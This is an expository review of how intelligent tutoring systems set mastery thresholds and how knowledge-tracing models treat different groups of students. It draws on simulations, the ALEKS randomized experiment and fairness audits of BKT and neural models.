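The model behind this rule extends BKT from two states to several levels. Students at higher levels are more likely to answer correctly, and each exercise may move a student up one level. In one example, a simulated student makes mistakes throughout the first 11 answers and then gets eight right in a row. The probability that the student has reached the required level is 0.01 after five answers, 0.26 after ten and 0.97 after 19. A rule of three correct answers in a row would have moved this student on after the 14th answer.

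Pelánek then fitted ordinary BKT to students simulated in this way. Those who had fully learned the skill rarely made mistakes, yet the fitted slip rate was 0.31 when he used 15 answers per student and 0.07 when he used 50. BKT has no state for a half-learned skill, so the fit treated the mixed answers of students at that stage as slips and guesses. Its estimates then crossed the mastery threshold too early, as in Doroudi and Brunskill's simulation of gradual learning. With the threshold at 0.95, this happened for nearly every student in Pelánek's simulation.

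The comparison favors Pelánek's model because he used it to generate the data, and he doesn't suggest that developers adopt it. He advises keeping the estimate of a student's knowledge separate from the certainty of that estimate, even if only by recording the student's average performance and number of answers.

The thresholds in common use measure different things. *Personalized Stopping Rules in Bayesian Adaptive Mastery Assessment* (Sapountzi, Bhulai and colleagues, 2021) lists 95% certainty of mastery for Bayesian models, a 50% to 70% chance of a right answer for models that treat ability as gradual, and three to five right answers in a row for streak rules. It also describes rules that end practice once the model's predictions stop changing. Such a rule ends practice both for students who have learned the skill and for those who are stuck, so the tutor has to record which happened.

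### How much practice is over-practice

*How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that over-practice can make up as much as 58% of all practice in an untuned system. This often-repeated figure comes from *Is Over Practice Necessary?*, a 2007 study by Cen, Koedinger and Junker of geometry lessons in Cognitive Tutor.

The 2007 study also tested a remedy. One group used a tutor with hand-set parameters, and another used a tutor with parameters optimized from data. The optimized group spent less time learning. Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues report in *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* that this group also scored slightly lower on a test two weeks later. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study does not rule out a small loss, although later papers sometimes report that there was none.

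Any count of over-practice depends on the estimate used to decide when the student had learned the skill. If that estimate is too high, needed practice counts as waste. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this happened in 2007, because students on another tutor who finished a lesson with an estimate of at least 0.98 did better in the next lesson than those who finished between 0.95 and 0.98. That tutor gave everyone about ten questions per lesson and had no mastery rule, so the students above 0.98 may already have been stronger.

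Changing the threshold can't remove all over-practice, because some of it comes from the exercises. In *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps*, Xia, Schmucker and colleagues (2025) studied 164 middle-school students solving equations. On simplifying divisions, the average student did 18.3 steps, 9.8 of them after the predicted error rate had fallen below 5%. On canceling variable terms, the same students averaged 1.1 steps, and only 6.7% reached mastery. Long problems end with the same easy steps, so students over-practise these and get little practice on harder ones.

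Xia and colleagues propose "fast-forwarding", which ends a problem early if the student has mastered every skill in the remaining steps. In a simulation with 10,000 students, it cut over-practice by 35.7% when the tutor was set to favor hard problems, but by only 0.1% when it was set to favor easy ones. It caused almost no additional under-practice. The gain depends on correct mastery labels, because fast-forwarding after a false one would skip the steps that could expose the mistake. Xia and colleagues see a related risk where one broadly defined skill hides a harder one.

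Students can also cause over-practice when the tutor lets them choose what to work on. Noh, Chowdhary and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 students at a time in *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning*, using parameters from real logs. In equation solving, students who always chose the skill on which they had least to lose did an average of 30.28 unneeded steps, compared with about 1.7 for students using seven other strategies. Limiting their choice to skills just short of the threshold cut the figure to 1.83 and barely affected the other students. The simulated students never got bored or changed their strategy, so the size of the effect in a classroom is uncertain. Even so, an auditor who finds heavy over-practice should check who chose the exercises before lowering the threshold.

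### The same threshold on six models

Companies sometimes replace the model inside a tutor but keep the old threshold. Meng, Zhang and Lin tested the effects of this in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (October 2026). They ran six models on four public data sets with 12 thresholds from 0.50 to 0.99. The models were BKT, performance factors analysis, deep knowledge tracing and three newer neural models that use attention (SAKT, AKT and SAINT).

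For each student and skill, the researchers found the first exercise at which the model's output reached the threshold. They measured what share of these student-skill sequences ever reached it, how many exercises that took, and what proportion of up to five subsequent answers were right. BKT's output was its mastery estimate, and the neural models' output was their next-answer prediction, smoothed to limit the effect of any single response.

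At a threshold of 0.80, these shares of sequences advanced:

| Data set | BKT | Performance factors analysis | Deep knowledge tracing | Attention models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments, US school mathematics | 88.9% | 33.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% to 12.7% |
| EdNet, Korean test preparation | 57.3% | 4.5% | under 1% | 0.3% to 2.8% |
| DBE-KT22, Australian database course | 66.7% | 56.0% | 100% | 100% |
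| Junyi Academy, Taiwanese school mathematics | 98.6% | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.8% to 6.1% |

If a school switched from BKT to deep knowledge tracing on ASSISTments and kept the threshold at 0.80, the share of sequences that passed would fall from almost nine in ten to about one in nine. In the database course the share rose instead, and every sequence passed under the neural models. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the course's small number of skills (13) and its high rate of right answers (71.8%). The rate of right answers can't be the main reason, since Junyi's was nearly the same at 69.8%. A designer therefore can't predict from the type of model alone whether an old threshold will be too strict or too loose.

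BKT's high numbers aren't a sign of quality either. On ASSISTments, the sequences that advanced did so after an average of only 1.4 exercises, so the threshold screened out very little. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.80 changed later success by no more than 0.005 on any data set. BKT also predicted poorly here, with an AUC of 0.567 on ASSISTments and 0.508 on Junyi, barely above chance, while deep knowledge tracing reached 0.750 and 0.701. This weak fit may partly explain why changing the threshold had so little effect, and a better-fitted version might respond more.

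### Why later success can rise when nobody learns more

With deep knowledge tracing on ASSISTments, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 increased the proportion of right answers after advancement by 0.131. Selection alone can produce such a rise, so the increase does not show that the stricter rule prepared students better.

Suppose 50 strong students answer 90% of questions correctly, 50 weak ones answer 50% correctly, and practice teaches none of them anything. Under a loose rule, all 100 advance, and their average score is 70%. Under a strict rule, 40 strong and 10 weak students advance, and the average rises to 82%. The average rises only because the group that advances has changed, and strong students now advance four times as often as weak ones.

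Meng and colleagues found this pattern when they divided students into quarters by earlier accuracy. Stricter thresholds did not reliably narrow the gap in later success between the strongest and weakest quarters. Where the gap shrank, it was partly because fewer of the weakest students remained in the comparison. The strongest quarter advanced up to 3.26 times as often as the weakest. At thresholds of 0.90 and above, 57% of the combinations they tested had fewer than 30 advancing cases, too few for a stable estimate.

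Students with weaker records are less likely to have learned the skill, so a ratio of 3.26 does not by itself show that the rule is unfair. The logs contain no independent test of what each student knew, so the study can't distinguish students who needed the extra practice from those who had already learned the skill. It also applied the thresholds to old data, so they never affected when a student moved on.

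To compare thresholds despite these conflicts, the researchers scored each one:

U = later success − a × practice − c × (1 − share advancing)

Practice is the average number of exercises before advancing, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A school sets the weight a by how much it cares about saving exercises, and c by how much it cares about letting students through. Suppose a is 0 and every ASSISTments sequence would have advanced at 0.50 under deep knowledge tracing. Raising the threshold to 0.80 would then gain 0.131 in later success and lose 0.887c because fewer sequences would advance. The stricter threshold would be better only if c were below about 0.15.

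The best threshold depended at least as much on the choice of weights as on the choice of model. Across 30 combinations of the two weights, the average best threshold ranged from 0.50 to 0.954 for the neural models and from 0.50 to 0.890 for BKT. The two averages differed by more than 0.10 in half of the combinations. In nine, where the weights favored saving practice and letting students move on, both averages were 0.50, the lowest available threshold.

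The study also measured the loss from reusing one model's threshold in another, using one pair of weights (a = 0, c = 0.05). Moving a threshold from BKT or performance factors analysis to a neural model led to an average loss of 0.060. Most of these transfers did little harm, with a median loss of 0.008, but a few did much more, with a loss of 0.221 in the worst case. BKT and performance factors analysis are both older, simpler models, but their outputs mean different things. Swapping thresholds between them led to an average loss of 0.058, nearly as much as moving to a neural model, though only eight such transfers were available.

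Finally, Meng and colleagues checked whether a school could set limits in advance, such as requiring that at least 40% of the weakest quarter's sequences advance and that the strongest quarter's advance at most twice as often as the weakest's. Some threshold met the limits in about 81% of the cases they evaluated, and meeting them lowered U by a median of 0.072. These limits control who advances, but meeting them isn't evidence that anyone learns more.

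### The ALEKS experiment

Separating the effect of a threshold from the effect of selection requires assigning thresholds at random. ALEKS did this from April 2023 to November 2024, and Matayoshi and colleagues, who work for the company, describe the experiment in detail.

ALEKS keeps a score for each topic, starting at 0. A right answer adds 1 point, or 2 if it directly follows another right answer. A wrong answer subtracts 1, though the score can't go below 0 and a second miss on the same question doesn't lower it further. Opening the explanation doesn't change the score, but it breaks the run, so the next right answer adds only 1. Five wrong answers in a row end the attempt. The paper cites a proof that the rule is equivalent to a simplified form of BKT.

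Students normally need 5 points on topics that the initial assessment classed as unknown and 3 points on those it classed as uncertain. A student who makes no mistakes reaches 5 points with three right answers and 3 points with two. A student who answers right, wrong, right, right has scores of 1, 0, 1 and 3, and so meets the lower requirement but needs one more right answer to meet the higher one.

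In the experiment, each time a student began a topic, ALEKS assigned the 5-point rule at random in 5% of cases and the 3-point rule in another 5%. The remaining 90% kept their usual rule. This produced nearly 33 million randomized attempts. Students mastered 78.9% of topics under the 5-point rule and 80.9% under the 3-point rule, and spent an average of 6.6 and 5.1 minutes per topic, respectively.

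The researchers measured retention with the ALEKS "extra problem", a question in each progress assessment that has no effect on the student's result. Its topic is chosen at random, so it doesn't depend on the student's performance or the tutor's estimate of what the student knows. The analysis used 1.4 million of these answers, from 806,279 students, on topics that the students had already mastered under one of the two rules.

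Topics mastered under the 5-point rule had slightly better retention. After adjustment for factors such as the student's starting knowledge, most of the differences were under 0.02, compared with overall retention of around 0.6 after several weeks. The advantage was largest soon after learning and shrank with time. The student's first action on the topic was a much better guide to retention than the rule:

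| First action on the topic | Retention, 5-point rule | Retention, 3-point rule | Average actions, 5-point rule | Average actions, 3-point rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.68 | 0.67 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Wrong answer | 0.58 | 0.55 | 10.1 | 7.8 |
| Opened the explanation | 0.56 | 0.53 | 10.5 | 8.3 |

Students who started with a right answer gained almost nothing from the stricter rule. Those who started with a wrong answer gained more, but their estimated advantage peaked at just over 0.04 and then faded too. Even under the stricter rule, students who started a topic with a wrong answer also got the probe wrong more than 40% of the time. Some of these errors came from slips and forgetting, so they don't all show that the original label was false.

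Selection also explains part of the small advantage, because slightly fewer students passed the stricter rule and those who did were probably a little stronger. A rough calculation avoids this by counting every topic that students started. Average retention over the three rows is about 0.63 under the 5-point rule and 0.61 under the 3-point rule. Multiplying these by the shares mastered shows that, under either rule, students mastered and later answered correctly about 50 of every 100 topics they started. At the average times above, 100 topics took 11 hours under the 5-point rule and 8.5 hours under the 3-point rule. The calculation ignores anything students remembered from unfinished topics, but it makes the stricter rule hard to justify as a general policy.

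Matayoshi and colleagues suggest using the 5-point rule less often. They would let students pass if their first two answers are right, and save the extra practice for topics with low retention, where it helped most. For the middle 90% of the 4,175 topics, the estimated gain from the stricter rule ranged from about 0.011 to 0.032.

### Why the raw comparison pointed the wrong way

Before the experiment, a simple plot of ALEKS data showed better retention for topics learned under the lower requirement. This was because ALEKS applied the 3-point rule to topics that students might already know and the 5-point rule to topics that they probably didn't, so the plot compared easier topics with harder ones. The difference in retention was therefore not evidence that extra practice harmed memory.

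Matayoshi, Cosyn and Uzun, in *Does Practice Make Perfect?*, avoided this problem without an experiment. ALEKS chose between the rules by comparing its initial estimate for each topic with a cutoff, so a topic just below the cutoff was about as hard as one just above it but got the stricter rule. They kept only the 1.9 million cases, out of 58.9 million, that were within 0.02 of the cutoff. Students mastered 84.7% of these topics under the stricter rule and 86.5% under the other. In this comparison, the stricter rule was associated with better retention at first, but most of the difference disappeared after several weeks.

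The randomized experiment later produced a similar result, except that the advantage seemed to level off slightly above zero. This agreement is useful for auditing tutors that can't run experiments, because many tutors assign practice by some cutoff. But the method only describes cases near the cutoff, and it fails if students or teachers can influence which side a case falls on.

### When a lower requirement produces more learning

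In ALEKS, students took longer under a stricter rule, but few gave up because of it. Quitting can matter more in other systems. In *Exploring Common Trends in Online Educational Experiments*, Prihar, Syed and colleagues pooled randomized experiments in ASSISTments, including several that compared requirements of two, three, four or five right answers in a row. Each comparison between two requirements included 846 to 2,030 students.

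Students who needed only two correct answers in a row learned more, on the study's measure, than those who needed three, four or five. Nearly all of the difference came from students who didn't finish. Higher requirements led more students to abandon the assignment, and those students received a score of 0 on most of the outcome measures. Among students who finished, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in learning.

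The zeros exaggerate the benefit of the lower requirement, since a student who quits after eight problems has probably learned something. Among finishers, the stricter rule didn't look better, even though students who finish a five-in-a-row assignment should be a stronger group than those who finish a two-in-a-row assignment. This suggests that the extra right answers taught finishers little, although the study tested 19 questions at once and Prihar and colleagues warn about chance findings.

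More recent ASSISTments logs support the explanation about quitting. In *When the Finish Line Moves*, Lim, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied a setting that adds a similar problem whenever a student makes a mistake. Students who got the added problem scored 0.036 higher on the next one, on a scale from 0 to 1, but their odds of finishing the assignment were 18% lower. Weaker students had the larger gain and the larger drop in completion. The odds were still 12% lower in a separate analysis that allowed for assignment length. The researchers suggest that students lose heart when the end moves further away. Teachers chose whether to turn the setting on, so other differences between classes may explain part of these results.

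A lower requirement should therefore work better when many students would quit under a higher one and the extra exercises add little for those who stay. Suppose 80% of students finish when the tutor requires two correct answers in a row, 70% finish when it requires four, and those who quit learn nothing. Each student who finishes under the stricter rule would then have to learn at least 14% more to make up for the additional students who quit. The case for a lower requirement is stronger if the tutor tests the skill again later, as ALEKS does, because it can then catch false mastery. The case is weaker if students work in supervised class time and can't easily quit, if later units depend on the skill, or if the student began with a wrong answer.

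### Choosing a threshold, and choosing it again

These findings suggest a procedure that a developer can follow, and that a buyer can ask to see:

1. State what a student should be able to do on leaving the skill, such as answering 80% of new questions correctly without help, and how sure the tutor must be of it. Keep these as two separate numbers.
2. Decide how bad false mastery would be for this skill compared with an unneeded exercise. Skills that later units depend on deserve a higher ratio.
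3. Replay old logs under a range of thresholds. For each one, record the share of students who advance, the number of exercises they need, their later success and the size of the group, both overall and by earlier performance. If the old rule ended practice at 0.95, the logs can show what a lower threshold would have done but contain few answers with which to judge a higher one.
4. Drop thresholds that lead to the same decisions as their neighbors, as 0.90 and 0.95 nearly do in the worked example, and any that leave too few students to judge. Keep two or three candidates.
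5. Assign the candidates at random to a small share of cases, and ask probes on randomly chosen skills days and weeks later. With retention near 0.6, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 1,500 probes under each rule, and detecting 0.02 takes about 9,400. Both figures rise if the same students answer several probes.
6. Compare everyone who started, including those who quit or ran out of exercises, and count the time they spent. Look separately at students whose first answer was wrong, since they may need a stricter rule than the rest.
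7. When the model changes, discard the old number. On the same logs, find the threshold at which the new model lets about the same share of students advance after about the same amount of practice, and use it as a temporary setting. The two models will still disagree about particular students, so send extra probes to those cases, then repeat steps 3 to 6. Do the same after refitting the model or rewriting the exercises, or when the school changes its mind about how much extra practice is worth.

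## Comparing the errors across groups of students

A mastery rule can work well on average and still move one group of students on too early while holding another back. Corbett and Anderson described this problem in their 1994 paper introducing knowledge tracing. As Doroudi and Brunskill recount, their model used the same parameters for everyone, so it overestimated what weaker students knew and underestimated what stronger students knew. Weaker students did more exercises than stronger ones, but still too few, and scored lower on the test than the model predicted. Stronger students did more exercises than they needed and scored higher than predicted.

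### The same four answers from a slow and a fast learner

Doroudi and Brunskill got the parameters in the worked example by fitting one model to two kinds of simulated student. Slow learners had a 0.05 chance of learning the skill at each exercise, and fast learners had a 0.3 chance. No student knew the skill at the start, and all had guess and slip rates of 0.2. The fitted learning rate was 0.096, which is too high for the slow learners and too low for the fast ones.

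The table compares the shared model's estimates with those from each group's true parameters:

| Right answers in a row | Shared model | Slow learner | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.657 | 0.215 | 0.742 |
| 3 | 0.891 | 0.547 | 0.944 |
| 4 | 0.972 | 0.837 | 0.990 |

The tutor labels the skill mastered after four right answers from any student. At that point, 16% of slow learners still lack the skill, compared with 1% of fast learners. A slow learner would need a fifth right answer for the true probability of mastery to pass 0.95.

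An auditor who checked calibration without separating the groups would find almost nothing wrong. About 3.8% of fast learners start with four right answers, compared with 0.8% of slow learners, so fast learners make up 82% of the students with this record. The true probability for the two groups together is 0.963, close to the shared model's 0.972.

Most students make mistakes before the tutor declares mastery, and by then more of the slow learners have learned the skill. In the full simulation, the false mastery rate with BKT was about 2.9% overall, 5.5% for slow learners and 0.3% for fast ones. With a rule of three right answers in a row, the rates were 10.3% for slow learners and 0.9% for fast ones. Requiring five in a row cut them to 0.4% and 0.02% but roughly doubled the unneeded practice. Adaptation still helped a great deal, because a course that gave everyone the same number of exercises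 would have had to give each student about 46 unneeded ones to make the gap between slow and fast learners as small as it was with BKT.

When Doroudi and Brunskill gave each group its true parameters, the shares became 3.0% and 2.0%. False mastery rose among fast learners because the shared model had required too much practice from them. Their unneeded exercises fell from 5.1 to 3.3.

That repair fails when the model's assumptions about how people learn are wrong. In Doroudi and Brunskill's simulation of gradual learners, one group improved twice as fast as the other. When a shared BKT model declared mastery, the slower group had a 49% chance of answering correctly and the faster group 60%. Fitting BKT to each group separately gave 45% and 56%, so the gap stayed at 11 points and both groups finished less prepared. Corbett and Anderson had found a similar limit when they adjusted the parameters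 to each student's error rate. The adjustment improved predictions of test scores, but in later experiments lower-performing students still tended to score lower, even though the model classified nearly everyone as having mastered the material.

### Do students learn at different speeds?

The simulations assume large differences in learning speed, but a well-known finding suggests that real differences are small. In 2023, Koedinger and colleagues analyzed 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students in 27 data sets, using a version of the additive factor model that gives each student a separate starting level and learning rate. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) summarize the results in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*. A student at the 25th percentile of initial knowledge needed about 13 exercises to reach 80% accuracy, and one at the 75th percentile needed about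 4. Students at the same percentiles of learning rate needed about 8 and 7 exercises.

Other researchers have found the same pattern in data from over 15,000 MATHia students. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports it for chemistry courses at two-year colleges, where students' mathematical preparation was related to what they knew at the start but hardly at all to how fast they learned.

If learning rates are this similar, the example of slow and fast learners above exaggerates one source of unfairness, but a shared model would still misjudge students because their starting knowledge differs. Take two students with the learning, guess and slip rates of the worked example. If the first has no chance of knowing the skill at the start and the second has a 50% chance, then after four right answers the probability of mastery is 0.91 for the first and 0.997 for the second. The tutor would compute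 0.972 for both. This error would be easier to fix than one caused by different learning rates, because a tutor can estimate a student's starting point from a pretest or from earlier skills, but needs many answers to estimate a learning rate.

Lee and colleagues give reasons to doubt the finding. They refitted the same model to 26 of the 27 data sets and, where they could, repeated the fit using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. With this restriction, the estimated spread in initial knowledge changed by a median of −1.5%, while the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%. In all nine data sets where they could fit short and long practice sequences separately, learning rates varied more among the short ones.

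One possible reason is that the model draws a straight line through each student's progress (on a log-odds scale), while real learning tends to be fast at first and then slow down. Another is that a mastery rule ends practice early for students who learn quickly, so the long sequences come disproportionately from students who are struggling. Lee and colleagues do not determine which explanation is right. The estimated spread in learning rates matters here because Doroudi and Brunskill's two kinds of gradual learner had rates of 0.05 and 0.10. Such a pair would be unusual in the original analysis, where the middle half of students fell within a range of 0.018, but ordinary in four of the nine data sets, where the short sequences gave a standard deviation of about 0.1.

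A replication by the company Campus AI avoids one of these problems, because its app picks skills largely at random and not by the student's performance. Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, found that students at the 25th percentile of initial knowledge needed 12.2 exercises to reach 80% accuracy, compared with 2.8 at the 75th percentile. For the same percentiles of learning rate, the figures were 8.3 and 7.0. But the median student practised only three skills, and the model pulls estimates for students with little data towards the average, which makes their learning rates look more alike than they are. There is good evidence that starting points differ a lot, but it is still unsettled whether learning rates are similar.

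### What the fairness metrics measure

To compare groups, an auditor first has to decide what should be equal. Each of the common metrics answers this differently:

| Metric | What it compares between groups | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of students whom the tutor labels mastered | Whether the groups really differ in what they know |
| Equalized odds | The share labelled mastered among students who know the skill, and the share among those who don't | Unequal errors at any other threshold |
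| Calibration by group | The share who know the skill among students with the same estimate | Estimates too vague to tell one student from another |
| AUC by group | How well the estimates rank students within each group | Estimates that are too high or too low for a whole group |
| ABROCA | The two groups' ranking curves at every threshold | The same shifts as AUC; in small samples it also mistakes chance for bias |

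Suppose 80 of 100 students in one group know a skill, 50 of 100 in another do, and the tutor labels every student correctly. The tutor satisfies equalized odds because neither group has any false or missed mastery. Statistical parity still shows a gap of 30 percentage points, which the tutor could close only by mislabelling at least 30 students. A parity gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the tutor made a mistake. Calibration by group would catch the error in the slow-and-fast example, where the tutor's estimate was 0.972 but the correct value was 0.84 in one group and 0.99 in the other.

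None of these metrics counts the time students spend. Doroudi and Brunskill consider an outcome fair if both groups end up knowing the same amount, even if one needs longer. Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, add that each student should reach that level in as few exercises as possible.

ABROCA builds on the ROC curve. To draw one, an analyst lowers the threshold step by step from 1 to 0. At each step, the curve plots the share of right answers that the model predicted as right against the share of wrong answers that it also predicted as right. AUC is the area under this curve, and ABROCA is the area between the curves of two groups:

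ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(x) − ROC_B(x)| dx

If two ROC curves cross but have equal areas beneath them, AUC shows no difference but ABROCA does. However, because ABROCA uses the absolute value of the gap between the curves, random bumps add up instead of cancelling out, so it is above zero even for a perfectly fair model. Borchers and Baker warned in 2025 that small groups and uneven shares of right answers make this inflation worse.

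In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) shuffled the group labels at random on individual skills, where the smaller group typically had 880 answers, and found a median ABROCA of 0.018. This chance value is as large as the bias they found in most of their models across all skills together. An auditor should therefore run the same shuffle many times and check whether the real value is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. Shuffling the labels by student is better than shuffling them by answer, because answers from the same student tend to be similar.

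The audits below mostly test whether a model predicts students' next answers equally well for each group, which doesn't directly show whether its mastery labels are equally accurate.

### Audits of real student data

Zambrano, Zhang and Baker (2024), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors*, found almost no difference between groups. They tested BKT on 5,856 MATHia students from 12 schools in one district in the northeastern United States. The AUC was 0.782 overall and ranged from 0.769 to 0.790 across groups defined by race, gender, income, special needs and English learner status. The largest gap was 0.017 between racial groups and 0.033 between combinations of groups, such as Asian students who were not English learners. The extreme values came from small groups, one with only 14 students, so chance may account for much of these gaps.

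The researchers also tested detectors of careless errors. The detectors' estimates correlated with the target values at 0.84 overall and at 0.815 or more in every group. Because the target values came from BKT, these correlations show that the detectors copy BKT equally well for everyone, but not whether BKT is equally good at identifying carelessness in each group.

*Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability* (Stinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also studied MATHia but grouped students by reading ability. The data covered 8,549 students over two school years and the 50 most-used skills. A separate model estimated each student's reading ability from their behavior in an introductory lesson, and the researchers called the lowest quarter "emerging readers".

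On average, the bias was small. In 2021–22, emerging readers got 68.7% of first attempts right and BKT predicted 70.8%, while other students got 77.6% right and BKT predicted 75.2%. BKT overestimated emerging readers by about two points and underestimated the others by about as much, which is the pattern Corbett and Anderson had described. The following year's errors went in the same direction but were smaller. Errors were typically about the same size in both groups, so a metric that ignores their direction would not reveal the bias.

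The differences on some skills were much larger. On "apply exponent", BKT predicted mastery for about 41% of emerging readers and 67% of the others, a gap of 26 points. The gap was 17.5 points on "identifying units" and under one point on "geometric transform". Of the 50 skills, 36 had a parity gap against emerging readers. Some of the exponent gap surely reflects real differences in performance, but an average gap of 18 points remained when the researchers compared students whose answers had been equally right or wrong.

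A September 2026 audit by Dang and colleagues covers four neural networks that predict students' next answers: deep knowledge tracing, a model with a separate memory for concepts (DKVMN), and the attention models SAKT and AKT. The team trained each model on 15.9 million answers from 118,971 students on the mathematics platform Eedi, and on 166,875 assessments from 19,822 students at Britain's Open University.

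On Eedi, all four models predicted less well for students from poorer families, identified by their eligibility for free school meals or similar support. AUC was 1.8 to 2.3 points lower for these students, and ABROCA was 0.018 to 0.023. None of 200 random shuffles produced an ABROCA that high. Gender made almost no difference on Eedi. At the Open University, all four models predicted less well for women, though for one model the result was no longer significant after correcting for the 44 tests in the audit. The deprivation of students' home areas made no detectable difference.

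Even these results depended on what counted as a right answer. The researchers counted an Open University score of at least 70 as right. With a cutoff of 60, the gender bias was no longer statistically significant. With a cutoff of 40, the official pass mark, the gender bias was larger and the deprivation bias also became significant.

The most accurate model on Eedi, AKT, also had the largest ABROCA for poorer students. Its advantage came from learning how difficult each question was, and when the researchers removed that component, the extra accuracy and the extra bias disappeared. They suggest going back to an older model as one response to a failed audit. That seems unwise here, because AKT's overall AUC was 4.2 points above that of deep knowledge tracing, while the gap for poorer students widened by only half a point, so poorer students probably got better predictions too.

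As with reading ability, the bias varied by skill. The worst of 195 skills had an ABROCA of 0.122, more than five times the overall figure. Up to 39 skills had differences too large to attribute to chance, although this count is probably too high because the researchers shuffled answers rather than students.

The audits are compatible because they measured different things. Zambrano and colleagues measured ranking across all skills together, using AUC, which can't detect a shift that affects a whole group. If a model added 0.02 to every estimate for emerging readers, their AUC would stay the same. Stinar and colleagues measured the shift skill by skill, and a small average gap can conceal large gaps on individual skills. They also studied a group that school records don't normally list. The neural models came from other platforms, with different students and exercises. MATHia's developers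 have spent two decades rewriting exercises that BKT predicted poorly, and few other developers can assume that their content fits their model so well.

### How equal AUC can hide unequal teaching

Tschiatschek and colleagues built a case in which a model looks fair by AUC and teaches very unfairly. They simulated two groups learning 20 skills. One group learned slowly (0.1) and guessed right often (0.4), and the other learned faster (0.3) and guessed right less often (0.2). The researchers then compared a single model with nearly equal AUC in both groups with separate models that used each group's true parameters:

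| Model | Group | AUC | Skills learned | Exercises done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | Slow, guesses often | 0.672 | 28.7% | 61 |
| Shared model | Fast, guesses less | 0.673 | 74.7% | 64 |
| True parameters | Slow, guesses often | 0.739 | 96.1% | 308 |
| True parameters | Fast, guesses less | 0.671 | 96.4% | 105 |

Both groups learned almost everything when the tutor used the true models, but not when it used the shared model. Yet comparing AUC across the groups makes the shared model look fair and the true models look biased.

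The shared model's parameters explain why. It assumed a learning rate of 0.65, so its estimate of mastery rose from 0 to 0.65 after the first exercise, whatever the answer. If the second answer was right, the estimate reached 0.97 and the tutor moved the student on. A student in the slow group had a 40% chance of guessing that answer correctly. AUC didn't reveal the problem because it depends only on the order of the predictions, while the mastery rule depends on their values.

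An auditor can catch differences in errors between groups by replaying the mastery rule on each group's logs and comparing how soon students move on from a skill and how well they do afterwards. A difference in false mastery is a more serious sign than a difference in exercise counts, because even a few percentage points more false mastery per skill can add up over a course.

### Reweighting and adversarial training

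Reweighting changes how much each answer counts when developers fit the model. Each answer's weight is P(group) × P(answer) / P(group and answer), which makes group and correctness unrelated in the weighted training data. In the Eedi test data, students from poorer families got 52.9% of answers right and the others 60.0%. At those rates, reweighting would count each right answer from a poorer student as about 1.11 answers and each wrong one as about 0.88.

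Reweighting made almost no difference in either audit that tried it. In MATHia, the gap on "apply exponent" was 26.2 points before reweighting and 26.3 after. In the neural models, ABROCA changed by no more than 0.0015. The result is easy to explain for BKT, because a reweighted model still has one set of parameters per skill and still gives two students with the same answers the same estimate. If reweighting had worked as intended, it would have made the model overestimate how often poorer students answer correctly.

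Adversarial training adds a second network that predicts a student's group from the first network's internal state, and trains the first network to prevent this. Dang and colleagues confirmed that the second network could do no better than chance at full strength, yet ABROCA stayed the same in seven of eight cases. In the eighth, AKT's gender ABROCA at the Open University fell from 0.019 to 0.004, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant and AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.711. A model can become equally bad for everyone this way.

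### Parameters for each student

Estimating parameters for each student is more promising, and it doesn't require knowing anyone's demographic group. Tschiatschek and colleagues propose a version of BKT that starts by treating each student as equally likely to be a slow or a fast learner. After every answer, it updates the probability of each type along with the probability that the student knows the skill. It then carries this information over to later skills.

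This can't help much at first. After four right answers on the first skill, the model would put the chance that the student is a slow learner at 18% and estimate mastery at 0.963, so it would still let the student move on. The benefit comes over many skills. The researchers tested it on Doroudi and Brunskill's slow and fast learners with a threshold of 0.95:

| Skills taught | Model | Slow learners: skills learned | Slow learners: exercises | Fast learners: skills learned | Fast learners: exercises |
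|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared BKT | 95.0% | 24 | 100% | 8 |
| 1 | Individual learning rate | 94.5% | 24 | 100% | 8 |
| 20 | Shared BKT | 94.5% | 467 | 99.7% | 170 |
| 20 | Individual learning rate | 96.7% | 493 | 96.7% | 120 |

Across 20 skills, the gap in learning disappeared. Slow learners did 6% more exercises and fast learners did 29% fewer. Fast learners also mastered slightly fewer skills, because the shared model had been giving them more practice than a 95% threshold requires. The method worked fairly well for a third kind of student that it had no parameters for. These students learned 94.2% of the skills.

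These students behaved exactly as BKT assumes, with one learning rate for all skills. A real student may learn geometry quickly and algebra slowly. For gradual learners, Doroudi and Brunskill's result suggests that individual BKT parameters wouldn't close the gap. If Koedinger and colleagues are right about learning rates, the starting estimate is also the better parameter to individualize. A developer could start there, because individualizing it needs less data and helps from the first exercise.

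### Whether to hide a gap from the model

Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri argued in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (November 2026) that developers shouldn't force a model to predict equal average success for groups that perform differently. Such a model overestimates the students who are behind, so a tutor that uses it would offer them less help, choose exercises that are too hard and stop their practice too early.

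They also calculate what removing the gap costs. For the best possible predictor, the smallest increase in mean squared error is

p₀p₁Δ² / R²

where p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' shares of the students, Δ is the gap the model predicts, and R² is how much of the variation in group membership the model's information about students can explain. If 26% of students are in one group, the predicted gap is 0.048 and R² is 0.02, the cost is 0.26 × 0.74 × 0.048² / 0.02, or about 0.022. The cost is high when the information that separates the groups is mostly the same information that separates students who know the material from those who don't.

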